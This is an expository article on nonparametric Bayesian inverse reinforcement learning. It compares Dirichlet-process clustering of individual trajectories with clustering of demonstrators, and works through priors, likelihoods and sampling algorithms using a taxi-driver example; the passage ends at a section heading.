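# Clustering trajectories versus clustering demonstrators in nonparametric inverse reinforcement learning

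## Reward types, trajectories and the people who produce them

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent wants from a record of what it did. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which scores actions and situations, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns a high score. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define IRL as finding the reward function that best explains the observed behaviour, which is usually a rather small set of records. Choi and Kim, in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, mention two uses of IRL, which are inferring taxi drivers' route preferences from GPS data and estimating patients' preferences in order to time liver transplants from living donors.

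Records like these tend to come from many people, who want different things. A trajectory is one recorded episode of behaviour, a sequence of states and actions. A demonstrator is a person or artificial agent that produced one or more trajectories. N is the number of demonstrators, n is the number of trajectories each of them supplies, and H is the number of decisions in a trajectory. In real data, n varies between demonstrators and H varies between trajectories, but treating both as constant keeps the formulas short.

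In a toy example, three taxi drivers (N = 3), Ines, Tom and Ravi, each work four shifts (n = 4). In every shift they come to ten junctions (H = 10) where they must pick the toll road or the back streets, so the log holds 120 decisions. Ines and Ravi take the toll road nine times in ten, and Tom takes it one time in ten. A reward type is a reward function that all members of a cluster share, and this population has two. The analyst does not know the number of types, K, and must infer it from the data. Before doing so, the analyst has to decide whether to cluster the twelve shifts or the three drivers.

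### From a reward to a probability

The usual model of the setting is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule T(s′ | s, a) giving the probability of reaching s′ after action a in state s, a reward R(s, a), and a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the present state and action. In one of Choi and Kim's test problems, the states are the 64 cells of an 8 × 8 grid and the actions are moves north, south, east and west. Each move fails with probability 0.2 and sends the agent in a random direction.

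A reward function could in principle assign an unrelated number to every state and action. Most work on mixtures of rewards takes it to be linear instead:

R(s, a) = w · φ(s, a) = Σᵢ wᵢ φᵢ(s, a)

The features φ describe the situation, and the weights w represent how much the person cares about each feature. Choi and Kim's simulated highway has six on-off features: one for a collision, three for the lane and two for the speed. Their three artificial drivers differ only in the weights. Two prefer to drive fast and avoid collisions, one in the left lane and one in the right. The third prefers to drive slowly and hit other cars.

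Rewards pay off over time, so a choice depends on more than the immediate score. The Q-function, Q(s, a), is the total discounted reward to expect from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. A perfect agent would always pick the action with the highest Q. People don't, and in 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made room for mistakes with the likelihood on which Choi and Kim later built. For a trajectory τ and weights w it is

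P(τ | w) = ∏ₕ [ exp(η Q(sₕ, aₕ)) / Σₐ′ exp(η Q(sₕ, a′)) ]

with the product running over the H decisions and the sum over the actions open at each one. This is a softmax: better actions get exponentially more probability, but every action gets some. The parameter η sets how reliably the person picks the better action. At η = 0 all choices are random, and as η grows the best action takes nearly all the probability. The toll-road habit of Ines and Ravi corresponds, at η = 1, to a Q advantage of about 2.2 for the toll road.

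Multiplying the probabilities of the steps together assumes that the demonstrator follows a fixed policy and does not adjust it based on earlier steps, an assumption Ramachandran and Amir state explicitly. The formula gives the probability of the actions given the states visited. It leaves out the transition probabilities, which do not depend on w and so do not affect comparisons between rewards.

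Papers differ in which Q they use. Ramachandran and Amir, like Choi and Kim, use the Q of an agent who will act optimally from the next step on. Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, use a softened version. Economists reached a similar model by assuming that people maximise but that a random private shock affects the value of each option. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that shocks of one standard form (extreme value) yield the same softmax choice probabilities.

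Different rewards can induce the same choice probabilities and so the same likelihood, as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) points out. This limitation matters a good deal for counting types. Doubling all the weights and halving η changes no choice probability. In a process with no end point, adding a constant to every reward raises every Q by the same amount, which also leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Ramachandran and Amir give a four-state example in which at least three quite different rewards explain the same policy. So if two people have different motives but identical choice probabilities, none of these methods can tell that they are different types, and only the prior can separate their weights.

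### One reward for everybody, or one for each trajectory

Suppose the analyst ignores the drivers' names and fits a single reward to the whole log. The drivers took the toll road at 76 of the 120 junctions, so the best single fit has everyone taking it 63 per cent of the time, which matches none of the three drivers. Using two rewards, one for Ines and Ravi and one for Tom, makes the full record about 10^17 times more probable than under the pooled reward.

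Katupilla and Lakshminath describe the result of pooling as "an average that represents nobody". In their simulated world of coloured objects, some agents seek red and avoid blue while others do the reverse, so averaging the two sets of weights cancels them out. Their experiment is weak evidence that pooling does harm. The pooled method scored zero at recovering the groups, but any method that puts everything in one group scores zero by construction. The pooled fit also had slightly lower error in the weights, 1.194 against 1.355 for the mixture, although the authors warn that the two numbers measure different things.

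Older experiments give better evidence for modelling more than one reward. In *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011) had a human subject drive a simulated car in four styles, from careful to deliberately destructive, and then tried to learn the aims behind a further drive in one of those styles. Clustering the earlier drives first produced much better policies than pooling all the drives, and also better policies than learning from the new drive alone. In *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011) used randomly generated decision problems with one 50-step demonstration per task. As they added tasks, the method that assumed a common reward slowly got worse, while the advantage of the method that allowed each task its own reward grew.

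How much pooling distorts the results depends on how many drivers share each reward. If 95 drivers in 100 shared one, a single fit would be close to it and would misdescribe only the other five. An analyst usually can't know these proportions beforehand.

The opposite approach is to fit each trajectory separately, which avoids the false average but leaves little data for each estimate. If Ines chooses the toll road 90 per cent of the time, there is a 35 per cent chance that she takes it at all ten junctions in a shift, which makes the maximum-likelihood estimate of her preference infinite. When her four shifts are pooled, the chance of an infinite estimate falls to 1.5 per cent. A prior on the weights keeps the estimate finite, but with so little data the estimate depends heavily on the prior.

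Choi and Kim used separate fits as their baseline. On the grid, with three true rewards and 40-step trajectories, clustering had no real advantage when there were few trajectories, because there was too little data for good separate fits or good clusters. As they added trajectories, clustering did better than separate fits. On the highway, with three trajectories per driver, they measured the value lost by acting on the learned reward instead of the true one. The average loss was 0.52 for separate fits and 0.35 for their nonparametric mixture. A mixture with at most three clusters, fitted by a different method that got stuck in poor solutions, lost 4.53, so bad grouping can be far worse than no grouping.

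### Leaving the number of types open

Several methods fall between these two extremes. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf give each demonstration its own reward but use a shared prior, so each reward estimate is slightly influenced by the other demonstrations without any grouping. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues group the demonstrations, but the analyst must specify in advance how many groups there may be. The Dirichlet process mixture, which *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) presents as the next step in this line of work, also forms groups but infers their number.

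The model works on units. For the moment a unit is simply whatever receives a label. Each unit i has reward weights wᵢ, and the model generates them in this order:

G ~ DP(α, G₀), then wᵢ ~ G, then dataᵢ ~ P(data | wᵢ)

The base distribution, G₀, describes what rewards look like before anyone has seen data; Choi and Kim use a normal distribution for each weight. G is a random distribution over rewards that varies around G₀. Arora, Banerjee and Doshi (2020) point out in *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* that G is discrete even when G₀ is smooth, so draws from G repeat. Units that draw the same w have exactly the same reward and form a cluster.

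Nobody needs to handle G directly, because the clusters follow a simple rule, the Chinese restaurant process. Units are like customers who enter a restaurant one at a time, and each either joins an occupied table or opens a new one. The tables are reward types, and their number is unlimited. If m − 1 units have already been assigned and cluster k holds mₖ of them, the next unit joins cluster k with probability mₖ/(m − 1 + α) and starts a new cluster with probability α/(m − 1 + α), where α is the concentration parameter. *Regime-Adaptive Bayesian Optimization via Dirichlet Process Mixtures of Gaussian Processes* (2026) gives the rule in this form. Larger clusters are more likely to gain members. With α = 1 and eleven units in clusters of 7, 3 and 1, for example, the twelfth joins them with probabilities 7/12, 3/12 and 1/12, and starts a fourth cluster with probability 1/12.

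Multiplying these steps gives the probability of a whole partition, meaning a complete division of the m units into K clusters. The first member of each cluster contributes a factor α. Later members of a cluster contribute 1, then 2, and so on up to mₖ − 1, which makes (mₖ − 1)!. The denominators are the same whatever the seating. Hence

P(partition) = α^K · ∏ₖ (mₖ − 1)! / [α(α + 1)…(α + m − 1)]

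or, leaving out the denominator, a probability proportional to α^K times the product of the (mₖ − 1)!. Miller (2018), in *An elementary derivation of the Chinese restaurant process from Sethuraman's stick-breaking process*, proves it without measure theory and credits the result to Charles Antoniak's work of 1974. Only the sizes of the clusters appear in it, so the order in which the units arrive makes no difference. For three units and α = 1, the single cluster of three has probability 1/3, each of the three ways to split them two and one has 1/6, and three separate clusters have 1/6.

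In the prior, the factor α^K favours extra clusters if α is above 1 and penalises them if α is below 1, while the factorials favour a few big clusters over many even ones. The posterior weight of a partition is its prior probability multiplied by the softmax likelihood of each cluster's data under a single shared reward, averaged over the rewards that G₀ allows.

### What a label attaches to

Nothing in the partition formula settles what a unit is. In trajectory-level clustering each trajectory is a unit and gets its own type label, whoever produced it. In demonstrator-level clustering, or tying, each person is a unit and gets one label, which all of that person's trajectories share. For the taxi drivers the two might come out like this:

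| Driver | Shifts | Trajectory-level labels | Demonstrator-level label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | I1, I2, I3, I4 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Tom | T1, T2, T3, T4 | 2, 2, 2, 1 | 2 |
| Ravi | R1, R2, R3, R4 | 1, 1, 3, 1 | 1 |
| Number of units, m | | 12 | 3 |
| Number of types, K | | 3 | 2 |

At trajectory level m = Nn, and at demonstrator level m = N. The papers use different notation, with Choi and Kim's M and Katupilla and Lakshminath's N both counting trajectories. Tom and Ravi are split people in the trajectory-level column because they each have shifts assigned to more than one type. Nobody can be split in the last column.

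The likelihood depends on whether trajectories or people are being clustered. For a trajectory's label, it covers only that trajectory's H decisions, ten in this case. For a person's label, it is the product of P(τ | w) over all n of their trajectories, so one reward has to account for forty decisions. Economists who study repeated choices often take the second approach. In *Sequential Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2026), the units are markets containing several firms, and each market draws its type once at the start and keeps it for every period of the data.

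Tying each driver's shifts to one type also changes the prior. Twelve shifts can be partitioned in 4,213,597 ways, and only five of those keep each of the three drivers' shifts together. Besides ruling out the rest, tying makes the Chinese restaurant process weight each type by its number of drivers instead of its number of shifts. A driver with forty recorded shifts would pull newcomers towards her type forty times as strongly as a driver with one shift under trajectory-level clustering, but only equally strongly under tying. A value of α also doesn't carry over from one model to the other, since at α = 1 the expected number of types under the prior is about 3.1 for twelve shifts and 1.8 for three drivers.

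The value of α also affects which clusterings are more probable under the prior. The trajectory-level column of the table has clusters of 8, 3 and 1, while the arrangement that doesn't split Tom's or Ravi's trajectories between clusters has clusters of 8 and 4. At α = 1, the second is three times as probable as the first. At α = 5, the value in Katupilla and Lakshminath's main experiments, the first is more probable by a ratio of five to three.

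Type 3 in the table contains only one shift, R3. Ravi may have wanted something different that day, a difference that a single label for Ravi would have hidden. Or R3 may have been an ordinary shift in which his choices looked unusual by chance, in which case type 3 is spurious, meaning that it matches no distinct reward function in the population. Ten junctions may well be too few to tell which explanation is right.

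## Deciding whether a type describes an episode or a person

Whether Ravi's odd shift matters depends on what the analyst wants to know. Trajectory-level clustering suits a planner who forecasts traffic at the toll gates, because she needs to know what kinds of shift occur and how often. She can count R3 as one more shift, whoever drove it. Demonstrator-level clustering suits a taxi firm that wants to give each driver a suitable route planner, because the firm needs to know what kinds of driver it employs, and Ravi's one strange shift is mostly a nuisance. Neither set of types is a more accurate version of the other.

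The two clusterings also rest on different assumptions about people. Every method discussed here assumes that a person's reward stays constant over some stretch of behaviour, since otherwise there would be nothing to estimate. That stretch is one episode in trajectory-level clustering and the person's entire recorded behaviour in demonstrator-level clustering. In that sense, trajectory-level clustering is already a form of tying, because it ties the H decisions of an episode together. The papers disagree about how long the stretch should be, and their reasons are of quite different kinds.

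### Labelling the episode

One reason to label trajectories is that people change their aims. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues give the example of a driver who wants to reach the shop safely one day and rushes to a meeting on another. They therefore treat an intention as belonging to an occasion rather than a person, and their algorithm computes the probability that each trajectory came from each of K intentions, ignoring which demonstrator produced it.

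Their other example is a train station, where some people buy tickets and go to their trains while others wait in a visible spot to pick up a passenger. A camera may record most of these people only once, and with one trajectory per person (n = 1), clustering trajectories and clustering demonstrators are the same model. But the types still describe episodes. Someone who picks up a friend on Friday may well take a train on Monday, so it would be a mistake to treat "picks up passengers" as a trait.

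Choi and Kim label trajectories for two reasons. The first is that they assume no information about which agent produced which trajectory, or even about how many agents there were. The second is that an agent's reward may change with the situation, even if that agent has supplied plenty of data. Only the first reason forces the choice of unit, since trajectories can't be grouped by agent if the agents aren't identified. Whether rewards change between episodes is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between populations. Both reasons lead to the same equations, so they are easy to confuse. But an analyst who knows which agent produced each trajectory, and still uses Choi and Kim's model unchanged, lets each agent's reward vary freely between episodes without necessarily believing that it does.

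Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf deliberately leave this question open, using the same model whether the demonstrations come from one expert attempting different tasks or from different experts attempting the same task. The model forms no groups, so it cannot split one person's demonstrations between types. However, if one expert supplied three of the demonstrations, the model's prior would make those three rewards no more likely to be similar than the rewards of three different experts. That could be a real drawback in one application they suggest, studying what motivates subjects in behavioural experiments, if each subject contributes many trials.

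An episode can be a sensible unit to cluster even when the demonstrators are known. *TRAIL-IRL* (Zhu, Fang and Zheng, 2026) clusters 140 autumn migrations by 79 white storks, so 61 of the trajectories are a further year from a bird already in the data. Its model treats all 140 as independent and sorts them by reward and by how random the choices look. Younger birds tend to fall into a class that flies south-west and older birds into one that stays in the north. Given that pattern, one label per bird could force its first autumn and its fifth into the same type. But with one label per episode, the mixture alone can't distinguish birds that changed as they aged from birds that had always differed.

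Some authors cluster trajectories but describe the clusters as kinds of people. Katupilla and Lakshminath allow the true reward weights to differ from trajectory to trajectory, yet call their clusters expert types. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, a dissertation on tutoring systems and clinical care, clusters student trajectories and refers to latent learner types, although it also argues that a student's goals can shift within a session, from cautiously asking for help to solving problems alone. The wording is mostly harmless if each student supplies one trajectory. If each supplies several, "learner type" suggests that all of a student's trajectories belong to the same cluster, which a trajectory-level model neither assumes nor checks.

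### Labelling the person

The panel latent-class model, which is standard in econometrics, assigns the label to the person. Panel data are repeated observations of the same individuals. In *A Latent Class Model for Discrete Choice Analysis*, Greene and Hensher (2002) apply the model to 274 New Zealand drivers, each of whom chose 16 times between hypothetical roads that differed in travel time, tolls and other respects. Each driver stays in one of several latent (unobserved) classes for all 16 choices, and each class has its own weights on time, cost and the other attributes.

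Given a driver's class, Greene and Hensher treat the 16 choices as independent, so their probabilities multiply. The analyst doesn't know the class, so the probability of driver i's whole record is an average over classes:

Pᵢ = Σₖ ρₖ ∏ₜ P(choice t of driver i | class k)

Here ρₖ is the prior probability of class k. The model can also let ρₖ depend on recorded characteristics of the driver. One choice does not affect the next, so in IRL terms each choice is a trajectory with a single decision.

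Greene and Hensher call the independence assumption "possibly strong" because unrecorded influences on a driver's answers may persist from one question to the next. They note that the model is not easily extended to allow for this. The same concern applies to tied trajectories. If Ines always avoids one junction for personal reasons, the model treats her habit as new evidence about her type on every shift, so its estimate of her type becomes overconfident.

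*Truly Batch Model-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning about Multiple Intentions* (Ramponi, Likmeta and colleagues, 2020) also labels the person. It assumes that the analyst knows who produced each trajectory and how many rewards there are. The method needs the experts' identities before clustering because it estimates a separate policy for each expert from all of that expert's trajectories. If a policy is optimal for some reward, no small change to the policy can raise the expected return. The method therefore estimates how small changes would affect each reward feature. It scores a set of reward weights by how far those estimates would have to move, relative to their sampling error, for small changes to yield no gain under those weights. Experts in the same cluster share a reward but have their own policies, so two experts can take different routes to the same goal and still share a type.

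One of their data sets shows why a trajectory is sometimes a poor unit to cluster. They study which posts 14 Twitter accounts chose to repost, and they cut each account's history into trajectories of ten tweets. These cuts suit the way they define their features, but there is no reason to think an intention lasts exactly ten tweets. If each trajectory had its own label, the types would depend partly on where the cuts fell.

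*Dealing with multiple experts and non-stationarity in inverse reinforcement learning* (Likmeta, Metelli and colleagues, 2021) uses two different units, so a reader has to check which one applies. For a group of drivers, Likmeta and colleagues use the method of Ramponi and colleagues and label each driver. They describe this as clustering the trajectories "or equivalently the experts", and cite Babeş-Vroman and colleagues for the idea. The two are equivalent only if each expert has a single intention throughout. Likmeta and colleagues assume this, but Babeş-Vroman and colleagues do not, since their driver is careful one day and hurried the next. Both papers write zᵢⱼ for the probability of membership, but i counts trajectories in one and experts in the other.

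The second model from Likmeta and colleagues deals with one operator, who controls a dam on Lake Como and whose priorities may change over the years. Each trajectory covers one year, and each label applies to an unbroken run of years. They considered treating every year as a separate expert but rejected this approach because one year gives a noisy estimate and because it would ignore the order in which priorities change.

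The trait that belongs to the person can be something other than a reward, such as expertise. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) presents a method for copying behaviour without inferring rewards. In it, each demonstrator has their own level of expertise, which applies to all of their trajectories, while the optimal policy is the same for everyone.

| Method | What gets the label | Does the analyst know who produced what? | Reward is constant over | Number of types |
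|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babeş-Vroman and colleagues | Trajectory | Not needed | One trajectory | Set in advance |
| Choi and Kim | Trajectory | No | One trajectory | Inferred |
| Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf | Nothing | Not needed | One demonstration | No types |
| Zhu and colleagues | Trajectory | Not used in the model | One trajectory | Chosen by comparing fits |
| Greene and Hensher | Person | Yes | All of a person's choices | Chosen by comparing fits |
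| Ramponi and colleagues | Person | Yes | All of a person's trajectories | Set in advance |
| Likmeta and colleagues, drivers | Person | Yes | All of a person's trajectories | Set in advance |
| Likmeta and colleagues, dam | Run of consecutive years | Yes, one operator | The run | Set in advance |

Most methods that label the person also fix K in advance or compare a few values of it. This is only a convention, since a Dirichlet process can cluster people as easily as trajectories.

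### Where the sum over types goes

Let τᵢⱼ be trajectory j of demonstrator i, and let sᵢⱼₕ and aᵢⱼₕ be the state and action at its decision h. Write π(a | s, wₖ) for the softmax probability of an action under the reward weights of type k. Let ρₖ be the share of type k. The likelihoods of the full data set are then

Trajectory level: L = ∏ᵢ ∏ⱼ [ Σₖ ρₖ ∏ₕ π(aᵢⱼₕ | sᵢⱼₕ, wₖ) ]

Demonstrator level: L = ∏ᵢ [ Σₖ ρₖ ∏ⱼ ∏ₕ π(aᵢⱼₕ | sᵢⱼₕ, wₖ) ]

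The two models have the same ingredients but differ in where they place the sum over types. In trajectory-level clustering, the sum is inside the product over a person's trajectories, so the model draws a type separately for each trajectory. Demonstrator-level clustering draws one type per person because the sum is outside that product, as in Greene and Hensher's formula. In a Dirichlet process mixture, the sum has infinitely many terms and the shares are random, but the sum's position at each level is the same.

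The effect is easiest to see with two types and a person with two trajectories. Let a₁ and a₂ be the probabilities of the first trajectory under types 1 and 2, and b₁ and b₂ those of the second. The person contributes

Trajectory level: (ρ₁a₁ + ρ₂a₂)(ρ₁b₁ + ρ₂b₂) = ρ₁²a₁b₁ + ρ₂²a₂b₂ + ρ₁ρ₂a₁b₂ + ρ₁ρ₂a₂b₁

Demonstrator level: ρ₁a₁b₁ + ρ₂a₂b₂

The last two terms of the first line split the person between types, and tying removes them. In general, a person with n trajectories and K possible types has Kⁿ terms at trajectory level and K at demonstrator level. A taxi driver with four shifts and two possible types has 16 terms at trajectory level, 14 of which split the driver, and 2 at demonstrator level.

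Tying also changes the weight on the terms that remain, from ρ₁² to ρ₁ in this case. Suppose type 1 takes the toll road nine times in ten and makes up two thirds of the population, while type 2 takes it one time in ten. If all four of Ines's shifts are typical of type 1, the trajectory-level model multiplies by that type's share four times, giving (2/3)⁴ ≈ 0.20, while the tied model multiplies by it once, giving 0.67. Her record is therefore about 3.4 times more probable under tying, with the same reward functions. For Tom, whose type has a share of one third, the factor is 27. Data from consistent people therefore support the tied model, and more strongly if their type is rare.

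People who change have the opposite effect. Suppose a fourth driver, Lena, takes the toll road at nine of ten junctions on Monday and at one of ten on Tuesday. Trajectory-level clustering puts Monday in type 1 and Tuesday in type 2, with odds of tens of millions to one each time. Under tying, Monday's choices favour type 1 by a factor of 9⁸, about 43 million, and Tuesday's favour type 2 by the same factor. The evidence cancels, leaving the prior odds of two to one. This uncertainty arises because the model cannot represent a change in Lena's behaviour, not because there is too little data.

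With a Dirichlet process, the tied model can also open a new type, which may be worse. A type that takes the toll road half the time makes Lena's two shifts about 27,000 times more probable than either existing type does, but it describes neither Monday nor Tuesday. So tying prevents the model from splitting one person across types, but it can still produce spurious types if the assumption of a stable reward fails.

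The place of the sum also determines whether a person's past trajectories help predict the next one. In the trajectory-level model, once the rewards and shares are given, Ines's first four shifts carry no information about her fifth. The probability that she takes the toll road is 2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.1, or 63 per cent, the same as with the single pooled reward. Under the tied model, it is 90 per cent. Choi and Kim's rule for a new trajectory also bases its starting odds on the sizes of the clusters, regardless of who is driving. An analyst who knows which shifts were Ines's could forecast from their labels, but that adds an assumption about people that the mixture doesn't contain.

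Even the shares mean different things, since ρₖ is a share of episodes at trajectory level and a share of people at demonstrator level.

### What settles the unit

The records often determine whether a type can describe a person. Without names or some substitute for them, only trajectory-level clustering is possible, and the resulting types describe episodes. A substitute may not identify a single person. The Twitter accounts that Ramponi and colleagues clustered included one belonging to a company, and more than one person may run such an account. Similarly, two drivers may share a taxi with one number plate. Names are worth keeping even for a trajectory-level analysis, since without them nobody can find out afterwards which people the model has assigned to more than one cluster.

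If the trajectories are labelled with demonstrators' names, the next consideration is how much time each demonstrator's trajectories span. Each driver in the study by Likmeta and colleagues supplied 50 trajectories of 40 seconds, or about 33 minutes of driving. Assuming a stable reward is reasonable over half an hour but much riskier over several years of a stork's life. However, mood, tiredness or a misunderstanding of the task can affect a whole session, so episodes that are close together are less likely to be independent. Greene and Hensher doubted independence in such a setting, where people answered a series of questions in one interview.

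The choice also depends on what else changed between episodes. In the simulated-car experiment by Babeş-Vroman and colleagues, one human subject drove in all four styles, so clustering by person would have given the entire data set a single label. If an experimenter gives instructions and records them, it is probably better to cluster pairs of person and instruction, requiring trajectories to share a label only when they share both. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues point out that if the recorded label already identifies the objective, the problem splits into separate IRL problems and needs no clustering. Circumstances can also be included in the state. A single reward can describe a driver who takes the toll road only when a passenger has a flight to catch, provided the log records the flight. Otherwise, the driver will appear to have two rewards.

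If these considerations leave both units open, the choice should depend on the intended use. A system that observes a new episode and has to infer the demonstrator's goal, which is how Babeş-Vroman and colleagues apply their clusters, needs types of episode. Types of person are needed when the decision is about a person, as when Likmeta and colleagues suggest using their clusters to find drivers with unsafe habits and drop their demonstrations from the training data for self-driving cars. One bad trajectory is weak evidence of an unsafe habit, and a method that labels trajectories would leave the analyst to decide how many bad ones make a bad driver. A clinic that adapts treatment to a patient's preferences also needs types of person, unless it can ask again at each visit, in which case the patient's preference that day may be what it needs.

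## Fitting the mixture at each level

There are about 52 trillion ways to divide 20 people into types, and each requires averaging over unknown rewards, so computing the exact posterior is infeasible. The usual substitute is Markov chain Monte Carlo, in which a program starts with one guess at all the labels and rewards and repeatedly changes it at random. The rules for these changes make the program spend time on each guess in proportion to its posterior probability. If two shifts share a label in 80 per cent of the program's later guesses, the estimated probability that they share a type is 0.8. Choi and Kim's sampler works this way on trajectories. Converting it to cluster people takes a few lines of code, but one natural-looking conversion gets the prior badly wrong.

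### Sampling labels for trajectories

The current guess consists of a label for each of the m = Nn trajectories and a set of reward weights for each type in use. Choi and Kim update it in sweeps. In each sweep, the sampler takes the trajectories in turn and does the following with each:

1. Set the trajectory aside and propose a label from the Chinese restaurant process, as if that trajectory were the last customer to arrive. The size mₖ of type k counts only the other trajectories.
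2. If the proposal is a new type, draw its reward weights from the base distribution G₀.
3. Accept the proposal with probability min{1, P(τ | w*) / P(τ | w)}, where w* are the weights of the proposed type and w those of the current one. On rejection, keep the old label. Delete any type that has lost its last member.

After all the labels have had their turn, the sampler adjusts the weights of each type.

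Step 3 omits α and the cluster sizes because step 1 already uses them. The general Metropolis-Hastings rule compares the posterior probabilities of the two states, then corrects for the probabilities of proposing the move and its reverse. *Markov Chain Sampling Methods for Dirichlet Process Mixture Models* (Neal, 2000) lists this label step as Algorithm 5 and shows that when proposals come from the prior, the prior cancels and leaves only the likelihoods.

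Suppose all four of Tom's toll-road choices fell in his shift T4, which is currently in type 1. The other eleven shifts form clusters of 7, 3 and 1. At α = 1, the sampler proposes type 2 with probability 3/12 and always accepts, because type 2 makes T4's choices 81 times more probable. Once T4 is in type 2, the sampler proposes type 1 with probability 7/12 but accepts with probability 1/81. The long-run odds are therefore 3 × 81 to 7, or about 35 to 1, in favour of type 2. These match the posterior odds, which are the likelihood ratio times the ratio of cluster sizes.

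For the reward step, let f(w) be the prior density of a type's weights multiplied by the likelihood of every trajectory with that label. Choi and Kim propose

w* = w + (δ²/2) ∇log f(w) + δε

where δ is a step size and ε is a vector of standard normal noise. The gradient ∇log f(w) points towards weights that explain the cluster better, so proposals tend to drift uphill. The sampler accepts w* with probability

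min{1, f(w*) g(w*, w) / [f(w) g(w, w*)]}

where g(x, y), the density of proposing y from x, is proportional to exp(−‖y − x − (δ²/2)∇log f(x)‖² / 2δ²). The two g factors correct for the drift, which makes some moves easier to propose than their reverses. Choi and Kim's printed formula has x − y where their own proposal rule requires y − x, so code copied from it would accept moves with the wrong probabilities. Katupilla and Lakshminath leave out the gradient and add plain noise, which is simpler but usually explores more slowly.

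The reliability parameter η stays fixed throughout. Zhu and colleagues point out that Choi and Kim use one value for everybody, so the model can only represent differences in how consistently people choose as differences in reward.

Neal notes that the label step considers a new type only in proportion to α, which is a weakness. A sweep over m trajectories proposes an average of mα/(m − 1 + α) new types, which is exactly one when α = 1, however many trajectories there are. Most of these draws from G₀ will fit badly. Neal's Algorithm 8 considers new types at every update. It draws r spare sets of weights from G₀, then picks a label at random from the existing types and the spares, with probability proportional to mₖP(τ | wₖ) for a type and (α/r)P(τ | w) for a spare. The result is correct for any r, but if a trajectory is the only member of its type, that type's weights must serve as one of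 the spares. A program that replaces them with a new draw will sample from the wrong distribution, because it keeps discarding good new types soon after finding them. In IRL, the program must also solve the decision process for each spare, since the Q-function depends on the weights, whereas it can store the Q-functions of existing types.

Rajasekaran, Zhang and Fu (2018), in *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering*, fit a trajectory-level mixture with expectation-maximization instead of sampling. Their method gives each trajectory a probability of belonging to each type, then re-estimates the rewards with those probabilities as weights. They keep the restaurant-process rule for opening types. To save computation, they take one gradient step per round instead of solving every IRL problem fully, and they resample the labels to remove unlikely new types. The procedure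 converges to a local optimum, so running it from several starting points is worthwhile. Arora and colleagues combine clustering and reward learning in a single optimisation, with a term that favours few types by penalising evenly spread shares. An analyst could make either method cluster people instead of trajectories by multiplying the likelihoods of each person's trajectories and computing the shares over people.

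### Sampling labels for people

Psychologists have used the demonstrator-level model for some time, though not with rewards. In Navarro, Griffiths and colleagues (2006), in *Modeling individual differences using Dirichlet processes*, each subject supplies several observations but has a single parameter value, and a Dirichlet process generates those values across subjects. They applied the model to category learning, choice of publication outlets and web browsing. With the softmax policy in place of their response model, the label step for person i becomes:

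1. Set the person aside, with all their trajectories. Propose existing type k with probability mₖ/(N − 1 + α), where mₖ now counts the other people of that type, or a new type with probability α/(N − 1 + α).
2. If the proposal is a new type, draw its weights from G₀.
3. Accept with probability min{1, ∏ⱼ P(τᵢⱼ | w*) / ∏ⱼ P(τᵢⱼ | w)}, and on acceptance relabel all the person's trajectories at once.

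The reward step needs no change, because f(w) was already a product over all the trajectories in the type. People may supply different numbers of trajectories, but this only changes the number of factors in each person's product. These products get very small, so the program should add logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities.

The count in step 1 is easier to get wrong than the restriction on labels or the longer product. Suppose the analyst relabels whole people but leaves mₖ counting trajectories. If everyone supplied n trajectories, this is equivalent to tying with α/n in place of α, which is a tenfold change for n = 10 but still a proper model. If the numbers differ, the updates are inconsistent. Suppose one person supplied forty trajectories and another supplied four. The prior odds of joining the other person's type rather than a new one are 40 to α when the sampler updates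 the second person, but 4 to α when it updates the first. No single prior probability that the two share a type is consistent with both.

### How the prior changes

Adding up each unit's chance of opening a new type gives the expected number of types among m units,

E(K) = Σᵢ α/(α + i − 1), for i from 1 to m

and Lee (2026), in *Design-Conditional Prior Elicitation for Dirichlet Process Mixtures*, also gives the variance, the sum of α(i − 1)/(α + i − 1)². At α = 1, a study of 20 people has an expected 3.6 types, with a standard deviation of 1.4. If each person supplied ten trajectories and the analyst clusters those instead, the expected number is 5.9 and the standard deviation 2.1. Nothing about the population has changed. The expected count grows roughly as α times the logarithm of the number of units, so multiplying the units by n adds about α ln n types, or 2.3 in this case.

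The trajectory-level prior also makes it unlikely that a person's trajectories stay together. The order of arrival makes no difference, so suppose one person's ten trajectories come first. The second joins the first with probability 1/(1 + α), the third joins them with probability 2/(2 + α), and so on. The probability that all ten share a type is

∏ⱼ j/(j + α), for j from 1 to 9

At α = 1, the product simplifies to 1/10. At α = 5, the value Katupilla and Lakshminath use, it is 1/2002, or about 0.0005. The other people's trajectories don't affect either figure.

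The prior does not use demonstrators' names. Lee gives the probability that two randomly chosen units share a cluster as 1/(1 + α), which is one half at α = 1. Under trajectory-level clustering, this probability is the same for two of Ines's shifts as for one of Ines's and one of Tom's. Under tying, it is the probability that Ines and Tom share a cluster.

| 20 people, ten trajectories each, α = 1 | Trajectory level | Demonstrator level |
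|---|---|---|
| Units that receive labels | 200 | 20 |
| Cluster sizes count | Trajectories | People |
| Decisions in one likelihood ratio | H | 10H |
| Expected number of types under the prior | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| Largest possible number of types | 200 | 20 |
| Prior probability that a given person is not split | 1/10 | 1 |
| Prior probability that nobody is split | About 1/200 | 1 |

Almost all of the 1/200 probability in the last row comes from the single partition that puts all 200 trajectories in one type. The trajectory-level prior therefore gives almost no probability to a population with several types in which each demonstrator's trajectories all belong to one type.

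### Why a "must stay together" constraint is not tying

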